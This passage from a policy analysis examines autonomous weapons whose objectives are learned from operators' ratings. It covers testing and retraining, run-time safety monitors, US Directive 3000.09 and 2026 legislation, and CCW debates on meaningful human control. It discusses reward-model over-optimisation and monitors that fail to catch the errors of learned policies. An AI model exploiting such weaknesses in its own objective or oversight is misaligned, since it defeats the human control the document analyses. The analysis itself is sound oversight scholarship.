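Testers should next examine situations in which the reward model is uncertain. If the model consists of several networks, as in Merk and colleagues' quadrotor, testers can find situations where the networks disagree, run the policy there and ask operators to judge what it does. They should also search for behaviour that earns suspiciously high scores, since over-optimisation tends to lead a policy towards the model's mistakes. Looking for disagreement will not catch every mistake, because the networks can share one. Five networks trained on ratings of the descent towards the barn, with the farmer out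 of frame, may all score the descent highly.

Some conditions will differ from anything the raters saw. The X-62A's move from exact positions to an infrared sensor is an example. Pilots who had rated clips from the 2020 simulator would never have judged what an agent should do when its data on the opponent is poor or missing. Before testing, someone should list the sensors, terrain, seasons and kinds of opponent in the rated clips and compare them with those expected in the intended mission.

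Opponents will also try to create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. If they notice that a drone avoids people, they may park their launchers beside houses. The drone's behaviour there will depend on how its reward model weights one objective against another, which a few comparisons from quiet countryside won't have settled.

The remaining check is to retest the policy after every new round of feedback. Operators who rate fifty more clips may only want the drone to fly more smoothly, but retraining can change any part of its behaviour. Testers need a fixed library of scenarios on which to compare the old and new policies. They should keep most of the library from the developers, who will otherwise end up tuning the policy to pass.

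### What the rules require

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons already requires several of these things. It calls for realistic testing against adaptive opponents, an analysis of unexpected behaviour, and tests that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must go through appropriate verification and testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must look for new operating states and other relevant changes, and someone must monitor whether changes to the design or the surroundings require more tests.

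The directive's 2023 text has clauses on testing AI, but they specify no failure rates or numbers of runs. Instead, the directive makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, which is too strong for the 2023 text.

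These clauses fit a learned objective imperfectly. The phrase "design requirements" implies that somebody wrote the requirements down. The rule on later changes mainly covers safety features and operating states. A new round of ratings could leave those unchanged but alter which of two vehicles a weapon attacks first. A careful tester could treat this as a "relevant change", but the text doesn't mention the objective.

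The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, officials must see that unintended behaviour can be corrected in time. Both requirements are sensible when an enemy keeps changing tactics, but a force that retrains a weapon every week has only a week to collect evidence on each version.

Two other documents give similar guidance: the Pentagon's December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, and the British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, JSP 936. Both treat testing as work that continues throughout a system's life, but that general principle does not specify how many new test runs a fresh batch of ratings should trigger.

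The directive gives much of this work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for testing changes and directs data collection after initial testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The services still run their own tests, but the cut leaves fewer independent people to question the results. NOTUS reports that the Senate's 2026 defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

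### When retraining voids earlier evidence

Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the policy that was tested. Retraining produces a different policy, even with the same reward model, because training is partly random. A small change to the objective can also change the behaviour completely, as the battery weight did in the reconnaissance example.

Throwing away all the old evidence after each update would be wasteful, however. In any situation where the new policy fails, either the old policy fails too or the two policies behave differently. So

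$$P(\text{new fails}) \le P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{they differ})$$

Suppose the old policy passed 300 independent runs, which puts its failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Testers then run both policies through 3,000 simulated scenarios, and the policies make the same decisions every time, so the rate at which they differ is below 0.1%, also with 95% confidence. The new policy's failure rate is then below about 1.1%, with at least 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. Software compares the decisions, so nobody has to judge the 3,000 runs. If the policies instead differed in 60 runs, operators could concentrate on those.

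This works only if "differ" refers to something that matters, such as which vehicle the drone attacks and from where, because otherwise every small change in steering would count. The simulator's limits also apply. A force that wants to preserve a bound near 1 in 10,000 will need tens of thousands of paired runs after each update, which is feasible in simulation but not in the air.

Earlier test results can stop applying even if the policy isn't retrained. If a squadron moves from desert to a city, or the enemy starts using decoys, the earlier runs no longer represent the conditions the policy works in. Test results for a part that retraining didn't change can still be valid. For example, a drone with a separate, frozen recognition network doesn't need new recognition tests when its operators change how it weighs battery use against area covered, unless the new behaviour takes the camera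 to unfamiliar places or angles.

Lawyers and commanders use a coarser threshold. Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the scope of the approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Paired runs would at least give reviewers a measurement of the difference to discuss.

### Limits that can be written down

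Advocates of run-time assurance could reply that much of this effort is unnecessary. If a separate system stops every dangerous action, nobody has to prove that the policy's objective is right. The X-62A is good evidence for their view. Its safety trips let unproven agents fly at ordinary risk, and because the trips don't depend on the agent, the evidence for them remains valid after each round of retraining. Testing the agents themselves could not have achieved this in 21 flights.

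The approach can cover more than aerodynamics. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions, or to stop or ask the operator if it cannot. A monitor could block any weapon release outside a marked area, after a set hour or within 500 metres of a listed hospital. The user-set limits in the April 2026 tests are a step toward such a monitor. These rules depend on quantities that a simple program can calculate, and engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a neural network.

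The choice of target usually can't be reduced to such quantities. Suppose two trucks, one carrying rockets and the other water, are parked inside the permitted area, both 600 metres from the hospital. A weapon that attacks the water truck breaks none of the limits. To stop it, the monitor would have to tell the trucks apart, and in harder cases judge whether destroying the rockets justifies the risk to people nearby. The monitor would then need its own learned network, with the same testing problem as the weapon's. If both networks learned from the same footage, they might well make the same mistake.

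Designers could have the monitor block an attack whenever the reward model is uncertain. That would catch some errors but also block some lawful attacks, and it wouldn't catch errors the model makes with high confidence. Blocking an attack is also not always safe. The X-62A can level off and hand control to a pilot in the cockpit, but an uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to take over, and people may die if a weapon defending a ship against an incoming missile holds its fire.

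Run-time assurance therefore removes much of the danger of testing a learned policy in flight, and any such test should include it. But it doesn't show whether the policy would pick the right target. ACE's dogfights couldn't show that either, because the only other aircraft in the fight was the opponent the test's planners had already chosen.

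## US Directive 3000.09: approval and human judgment

In the United States, a weapon that picks its own targets usually needs permission as well as tests. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version dates from January 2023, and Jim Garamone's official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the directive's core as unchanged.

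### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and in a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the US presented this vagueness as deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a drone may search a valley for hours.

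The rule concerns the use of force as a whole and doesn't require a decision about each shot. A commander who knows how a weapon behaves and sends it into a particular area for two hours has exercised judgment, and officials could find that this was enough. Other clauses support the commander's decision by requiring operator training in the weapon's limits, an interface that shows its status, and clear procedures for switching it off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

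Feedback given during training doesn't seem to meet this rule by itself. Before development, officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment in the weapon's "planning and employment processes". Operators who rate ten thousand clips a year before an attack aren't planning it or carrying it out. Their ratings could still help a commander who understands what the machine learned from them. The Department of Defense also requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Bewley and colleagues' 17-leaf reward tree would meet this condition more easily than a neural network.

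### No human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves each attack, although many people believe it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the directive. Autonomous weapons by definition work without such a person, so requiring one would leave the directive's process for approving these weapons with almost nothing to approve.

Even officers responsible for new weapons have misunderstood the policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a colonel who set requirements for counter-drone weapons and who said in 2021 that policy required a human "within the decision cycle". Allen writes that the colonel "is simply wrong" and that the directive expressly exempted such uses from senior review.

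People have continued to make this mistake since it was corrected. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The same month, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the next version might retain human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems, but the 2023 version has no such requirements.

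The belief is accurate for semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators choose the targets. According to Just Security, there are also no known reports that the US military has deployed an offensive weapon that works without an operator choosing its targets. However, the directive provides a procedure for departing from this current practice.

### Two approvals

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, which means putting it into operational use. For that approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

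Each review has seven conditions. The review before development mostly concerns design and plans. For example, the officials must verify that the weapon's target selection and planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The review before fielding requires more evidence. By then, the weapon, its interface and its training must have been shown to allow human judgment, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

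Formal development starts fairly late, and in smaller programmes it follows the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. A laboratory can therefore collect ratings, train a reward model and fly a prototype before any senior review, and the objective may be largely settled by the time the three officials first see the weapon. Fielding has a broader definition, so a developer can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon in operational use a prototype.

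The directive mainly tries to prevent "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend as targets. A learned objective may reflect what the people who trained the weapon wanted rather than what the people using it want. For example, a commander might send a drone to attack rocket launchers when earlier ratings have taught it that fuel trucks are worth attacking too. The directive defines an operator as someone who operates the weapon, so an attack on a fuel truck wouldn't count as intended just because people who only rated clips wanted it.

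### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

Except for the one for semi-autonomous weapons, these exemptions cover only attacks on equipment and other materiel, not people. Exempt weapons must still meet the rule on human judgment and go through testing and legal review. Pentagon acquisition guidance must require developers to document why a weapon is exempt.

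Any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date for waivers or require anyone to announce them. But a waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the general rules on human judgment and testing still apply.

### A drone that learned from its operators

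The directive doesn't cover the unarmed reconnaissance drone, whatever its operators teach it. This leaves a gap, because where the drone learns to look affects which targets people find. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which might bring such a drone under the directive.

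An armed drone is semi-autonomous if an operator selects every target, however much the drone has learned. The directive's definition lets software find, track and identify potential targets, rank those the operator has selected, and decide when to fire. So operators could, without any senior review, train a reward model to choose which of five selected trucks the drone attacks first.

A drone that selects its own targets is autonomous. If it is designed to hunt rocket launchers, none of the exemptions applies, and it needs both approvals. The same is true if the drone can either select targets itself or let its users select them, even if the users mostly do the selecting.

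A weapon modified after approval needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones and the differences take it outside the approval's scope. The table applies this rule to two armed drones whose operators have given new ratings. The operator of the first drone selects each target. The second drone is autonomous and is approved to attack rocket launchers in open desert. The table's answers are an interpretation of the 2023 text and concern only senior review.

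| What the new ratings teach | Operator selects each target | Drone selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fly more smoothly | No new review | Almost certainly no new review |
| Search valleys before roads | No new review | Probably no new review inside the approved area |
| Put launchers that are firing ahead of parked ones | No new review | Unclear |
| Accept more people near a launcher | No new review | Unclear, with a strong case for review |
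| Treat fuel trucks as targets too | No new review, if the operator still selects them | New review, unless the approval already covers them |
| Attack without waiting for the operator's choice | Review, because the drone is now autonomous | Already approved |

The hardest case is the drone that learns to accept more people near a launcher. Its target list is the same, but the officials approved it partly because of how it weighed risks to bystanders, and that has changed. The directive doesn't specify whether "algorithms" means the network's structure, its trained numbers or the resulting behaviour, so a developer could argue that the algorithm is the same because only the numbers are different. For a learned objective, only the behaviour is a sensible test, since changing a few numbers can reverse a decision.

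Feedback on how drones move can also affect which targets they choose. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks. If operators had earlier praised clips of drones keeping up a chase, perhaps meaning to teach persistence, the swarm may now pursue any tank that could have belonged to the formation, and would then be choosing its own targets.

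### When an update becomes a new weapon

Allen asked in 2022 whether an autonomous weapon would need a new senior review every time someone retrained it. He warned that this requirement could make an already formidable process "insurmountable". He suggested that officials approve the method for producing new training data and testing updates, and list the new features that would require another review. The 2023 directive doesn't mention retraining, but nothing in it prevents officials from writing such terms into an approval.

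The terms of approval for a system that learns from operator feedback would have to cover who gives the ratings, what they can see, and which behaviour may change. For example, an approval could let operators retrain how a drone flies and searches, but not change its list of targets or how much risk to bystanders it accepts. Keeping these fixed would mean holding them outside the retrained network or testing them after every update.

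The directive is clearer about gradual change. Under it, a modified weapon is compared with the version that officials approved rather than with the previous version. If each weekly update changes a drone's choice of target in 1% of test scenarios, no single update looks substantial, but after a year the drone's choices could differ from those of the approved version in up to 52% of scenarios. Developers therefore need to keep a working copy of the approved policy and compare every update with it.

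The directive is less clear about who decides that a change is substantial. The military services submit weapons for review, and a working group can advise them on whether a weapon needs one, but only when they ask. The directive requires a written justification for an exempt weapon, but not for an update that a service considers too small to review. The service that wants the update therefore makes the first decision, possibly without leaving a record.

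The Army Research Laboratory hoped soldiers would teach machines on the spot, but doing this with an armed autonomous drone would also be difficult because every feedback session would alter the fielded weapon. Combatant commanders, who direct US forces in operations, must use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing and approval. That duty probably rules out learning in the field unless the approval covered it. Even then, the directive's testing rules for later changes would stop soldiers from simply retraining the drone between missions.

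### The overdue update

President Donald Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It called for an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September. By early December the Pentagon hadn't published one, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The White House also ordered an annual review of the directive, which, according to *Defining Autonomy*, puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

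The memorandum gives only general guidance on what the update should contain. The Pentagon must adopt AI that respects the chain of command and is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reward model trained by operators is one way to make a system steerable. But the memorandum doesn't specify whose objectives should count when operators disagree with one another or with their commander. Its emphasis on the chain of command suggests that the commander's objectives should count.

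Another clause affects who may retrain a weapon. It requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor's new reward model would presumably count as a material change if it altered which targets a drone prioritizes. The clause doesn't specify how senior the approving official must be. The memorandum also gave Pentagon and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and they might apply those methods to such updates.

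People disagree about how much the new version will change. *Speed Over Caution* suggests it may loosen the requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk uses. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would move too fast, and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He saw an opportunity for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

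### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has started on this in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June 2026 by 18 votes to 9.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a bill that would write the directive's review process into law and require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to record its target selection data and logic. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

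NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like, which is partly fair. The list specifies which controls a weapon must have, but not when anyone has to use them. An operator who supervises forty drones and never uses the controls could meet the list's requirements.

The record-keeping rule could matter more for learned objectives. After a bad attack, investigators would need the version of the reward model and the ratings that produced it, because a record that the model scored a truck at 8.2 would explain little by itself. The published summaries don't make clear whether "logic" includes these. The incident repository could also help, because testers could use near misses to find gaps in operators' ratings.

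The amendment would stop the Pentagon from abolishing its review of autonomous weapons by rewriting its own directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer overstate its effect when they write that it would effectively override Trump's memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. The process the amendment would write into law already allows officials to approve weapons that select their own targets, and Arms Control Today says that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of them. The amendment also gives a large role in testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

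The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the NDAA on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A subcommittee draft that the committee published includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a section on updating the policy for autonomous systems. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that it hadn't yet become law. These provisions therefore shouldn't be treated as current requirements, and the final text may differ.

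### A command built for fast updates

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned Pentagon organisation that could retrain weapons much more often. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to develop and buy equipment. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth wants troops, engineers and entrepreneurs to "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate" together.

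A preparatory team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill provides for a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems. Arms Control Today says the bill would require this command, while the committee's summary says the bill permits it.

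These announcements don't mention reward models or training on operators' ratings, but a command that brings operators and engineers together to make quick changes would be a natural place to try them. The same command could also develop a weapon, retrain it and use it in combat. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, defense agencies and Special Operations Command to submit new weapons for review. If the new command is to develop its own weapons, the updated directive should require it to do the same.

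### Safeguard or formality?

In a 2022 commentary, Allen argues that the directive works as a safeguard. A proposed weapon needed approval from two under secretaries and the country's highest-ranking officer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (replaced by the vice chairman in the 2023 version). Allen argues that the strongest proof of the review's rigour was that no part of the Pentagon had tried to get an autonomous weapon through it.

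That evidence is weaker than it looks, because no weapon has entered the review and so none has been rejected. Developers may have stayed out because the review was demanding, but they may also have lacked the technology or found it easier to have an operator make the final decision. Anduril's Altius drones fit the last explanation, since their operators still decide on each target.

The opposing view is that the directive is a procedure that permits almost anything. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Its main limits depend on undefined words such as "appropriate", "substantially" and "urgent", and the officials who apply them work for the department that wants the weapons. The law of war applies whatever those officials sign, and legal review is a separate requirement, but the directive itself sets no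 outer limit on what a weapon may learn to attack.

The numbers of weapons that officials have reviewed, rejected or exempted by waiver would help show which view is right. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The directive is probably a safeguard for a weapon whose objective stays fixed, because named officials have to confirm specific conditions and Congress can question them afterwards. Much more depends on the wording of the approval if the weapon keeps learning from its operators. An approval that fixes the permitted targets, limits the risk to bystanders and sets the tests for each update will restrict what operators can teach the weapon. But if officials simply approve a drone that learns from feedback, its developers can argue that the approval covers almost anything the drone learns later.

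## The UN talks: does feedback in training count as human control?

In the United States, officials decide for themselves what level of human judgment a weapon needs. Many other governments want an international standard, and have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the CCW is a 1980 framework with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a sixth protocol.

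### What the review conference decided

The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026, a day late. According to Jurist, a legal news service, it failed to adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Delegates instead gave the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They put off deciding whether it will be legally binding until it is drafted.

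Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold had expected both countries to push for voluntary measures and no firm deadline. The outcome leaves the voluntary option open but includes an end date.

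Treaty supporters are in the majority, though the published counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 130 states that favour a binding treaty in general, more than the CCW's total membership. It also lists 76 states that had accepted the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from halfway through the conference. According to Jurist, that count includes states that are only open to negotiating.

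The UN Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A binding definition of human control is now about two years away, if it comes at all.

### What the agreed text requires

The expert group had already adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument on 4 September, after its chair extended the last day. The elements are not binding, but they are the closest thing to an agreed international text.

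Paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes the weapons concerned as a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair understood this to mean that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the targets themselves if they have picked a particular formation. If they have only named a category and the weapon chooses within it, the weapon is still autonomous. On this reading, as under the Pentagon's directive, operators who teach a weapon to recognise rocket launchers have not selected its targets.

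The UN definition may cover more than the directive in one respect. According to EJIL:Talk!, it could include any sensor that can feed data to a network that selects and attacks targets. States might then have to review such sensors as weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. These could include an unarmed reconnaissance drone that learned from its operators where to look.

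An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible for using a weapon could anticipate and control its effects. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the final week, urged delegates to put "human" before both words. According to United Nations records, Greece also preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a government could describe a limit in the software as control.

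The December 2025 draft also banned using weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the ban was still in the draft when the final session began, along with a separate requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

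Delegations seem to have weakened the second requirement in the last hours of the talks. Huxiu's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the United States and Russia removed clauses on predictable and reliable operation, on ethical considerations and on human review of the targets an AI system identifies. The article is a weak source, and its headline wrongly says that the talks collapsed, when they ended in a consensus report. But Austria complained at a later meeting, recorded in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The chair told the same meeting that people must still be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

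If Huxiu is right, the text now puts more weight on a weapon's effects than on its inner workings, which would help developers of learned objectives. A commander may be able to foresee what a weapon will do in ten minutes over two kilometres of empty road, even though nobody can read a neural reward model.

Under the December draft, a weapon could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". By 1 September, Human Rights Watch was describing a stricter version, in which only a human could change the target and mission parameters. On the last evening, paragraph 36(d) still dealt with mission parameters, and Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraph allows a weapon to act autonomously within parameters a human has authorised beforehand.

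Türkiye added that the text doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the later meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. A government could therefore say that its operators' ratings are its method of control. Under the elements, other states would have little basis for objecting, except that the ratings don't serve the purpose of control, which is lawful use.

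### What makes control meaningful

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and called for such control over individual attacks. In its fuller account, the weapon must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user must have accurate information about the weapon, the intended result and the surroundings. Someone must also be able to judge and act in time, and to answer for the outcome. By this standard, a person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on doesn't have meaningful control, even though no attack happens without them. Commenting on one of the drafts that led to the UN elements, Article 36 called the link between human control and lawful use central to the text.

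The Red Cross points out that someone who launches an autonomous weapon hasn't chosen the specific target and doesn't know exactly when or where it will strike. It argues that control therefore has to come from limits on targets, time and area, and from a weapon predictable enough for those limits to work. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because other targets can change their status. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike.

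The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a different kind of account in 2018, adapted from theories of moral responsibility. They set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons for an attack disappear, the machine should stop. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the machine can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

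Neither condition requires anyone to be watching at the moment of attack, so a machine that acts alone can satisfy both. Having a soldier pull the trigger doesn't guarantee that either is satisfied. Training feedback therefore has its best chance of counting as human control under this account.

### What a written rule misses

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose one is designed to attack rocket launchers. Some months ago, forty operators compared clips of simulated attacks and consistently preferred those in which the munition broke off near a crowd. A commander now sends it over a stretch of road for forty minutes without a radio link.

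Engineers could have written the restriction by hand instead, for example by programming the munition to abort if ten or more people are within 50 metres of the launcher. The table compares that rule with the operators' preferences in three invented scenes.

| Beside the launcher | Written rule | Operators' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve soldiers loading rockets | Abort | Attack |
| Eight people at a bus stop as a full bus pulls in | Attack | Abort |
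| Twelve people at a market | Abort | Abort |

The rule matches the operators' judgments only at the market. Engineers could add clauses about soldiers and buses, but the rule would still miss other cases, such as a funeral procession. The operators' comparisons reflected who the people were, where they were heading and whether they were about to be hurt, and the operators never had to define a crowd. A reward model could in principle learn all of that. Merk and colleagues' quadrotor experiment gives this argument some support, since the annotator often disagreed with the formula they had written themselves.

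Someone who thinks feedback should count can also argue that an operator with a blurred picture and three seconds to decide is in the loop but may contribute only a reflex. The forty operators had time to think. If control means that human reasons govern what the weapon does, their judgments might well provide more of it than a hurried button press.

This argument holds only if the munition learned the operators' reason, not something that merely accompanied it. If every crowd in the clips stood among market stalls, the network may have learned to avoid stalls. Testers could check this by editing simulated scenes to remove the people and leave the stalls, and then doing the reverse. If the munition aborts over an empty market and attacks beside a group of people in a bare field, it isn't tracking anyone's reasons, however well it agreed with the operators on the original clips.

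Tracing is harder to satisfy. The operators know why they preferred one clip to another, but not where the munition will fly. The engineers know how the training worked, but perhaps not what the network learned from it. The commander knows the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person with enough understanding, so it doesn't suffice for three people to understand a part each. An engineer who had tested the abort behaviour thoroughly and explained it to the commander might meet the condition. But then much of the control would come from the testing and the explanation, and the feedback alone would not be enough.

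### This attack, on this day

The main objection is that the law of war requires a judgment about each particular attack. Whoever plans or decides on an attack has to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they anticipate, and call it off if the harm would be excessive. The operators who compared clips couldn't do this for the commander's attack, because one of the two things to be weighed didn't exist yet.

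Suppose the munition finds a launcher beside a well where six people are drawing water. On Tuesday the launcher's crew is about to fire at a town, but on Thursday the launcher is out of rockets and waiting for a tow. The two scenes look identical from the air, as they would have in a clip. Whatever the munition learned, it will do the same thing on both days, though an attack that might be defensible on Tuesday would be very hard to defend on Thursday. More ratings wouldn't help, because the munition doesn't receive the intelligence reports that distinguish the two situations.

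The objection about timing also undermines the claim that feedback carries human reasons into the attack, since feedback can carry only the reasons operators had when they gave it.

Defenders of feedback could reply that soldiers also follow general rules that strangers wrote months earlier, and nobody concludes that armies have lost control of them. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks control must be exercised entirely in the last few seconds. But a soldier interprets the rules of engagement on the spot, can be told about the empty launcher, and can ask for orders when the rules don't fit, whereas the munition has no radio link and applies whatever it learned.

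A better reply combines the training with the decision to launch. Each morning the commander could set the munition to accept less risk to bystanders, or none, depending on the value of the launchers that day. The commander would also choose the road and the forty minutes. Those choices could put the attack under human control. The feedback would help, because a munition that avoids crowds sensibly is easier to use lawfully than one that counts heads, but the control would still come from the commander's choices. If the same munition were sent across a whole province for a week, the forty operators' judgments would be just as good, but nobody could say what it was likely to hit.

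The December draft fits this division of labour. It called for human judgement and control "across the lifecycle", which could include operators training a weapon. But it also called for the people responsible for a weapon's *use* to be able to anticipate its effects, and training feedback can't do that for them. On the Red Cross's account, too, feedback that makes the munition more predictable supports control, but limits on time, place and target are also needed.

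### Inheriting a stranger's objective

Commanders have always used weapons that other people designed. An artillery officer doesn't need to know who chose a shell's filling, because a table gives the area that the fragments will cover. A reward model comes with no such table. The commander of the loitering munition has heard that it "aborts near crowds", but not whether a crowd means eight people or eighty, or whether people inside a parked bus count.

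Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control. Users can have this without understanding the neural network, just as a driver can understand what brakes do without knowing any hydraulics. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives the example of older defensive weapons that fire only at munitions and projectiles in the sky. Their operators are more likely to know what might set them off because the target profile is so simple, whereas a learned concept of a crowd is complex.

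A misunderstanding here could do harm, even though the restriction itself can only stop attacks, because a restriction also changes what a commander is willing to try. Suppose that without it, the commander would keep the munition away from the market road altogether, but trusting it, the commander sends munitions there twenty times when a launcher has a crowd beside it. If the restriction works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one attack into a crowd. Without the restriction, there would have been none. The commander would need to know the 95% figure, not just the phrase, to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

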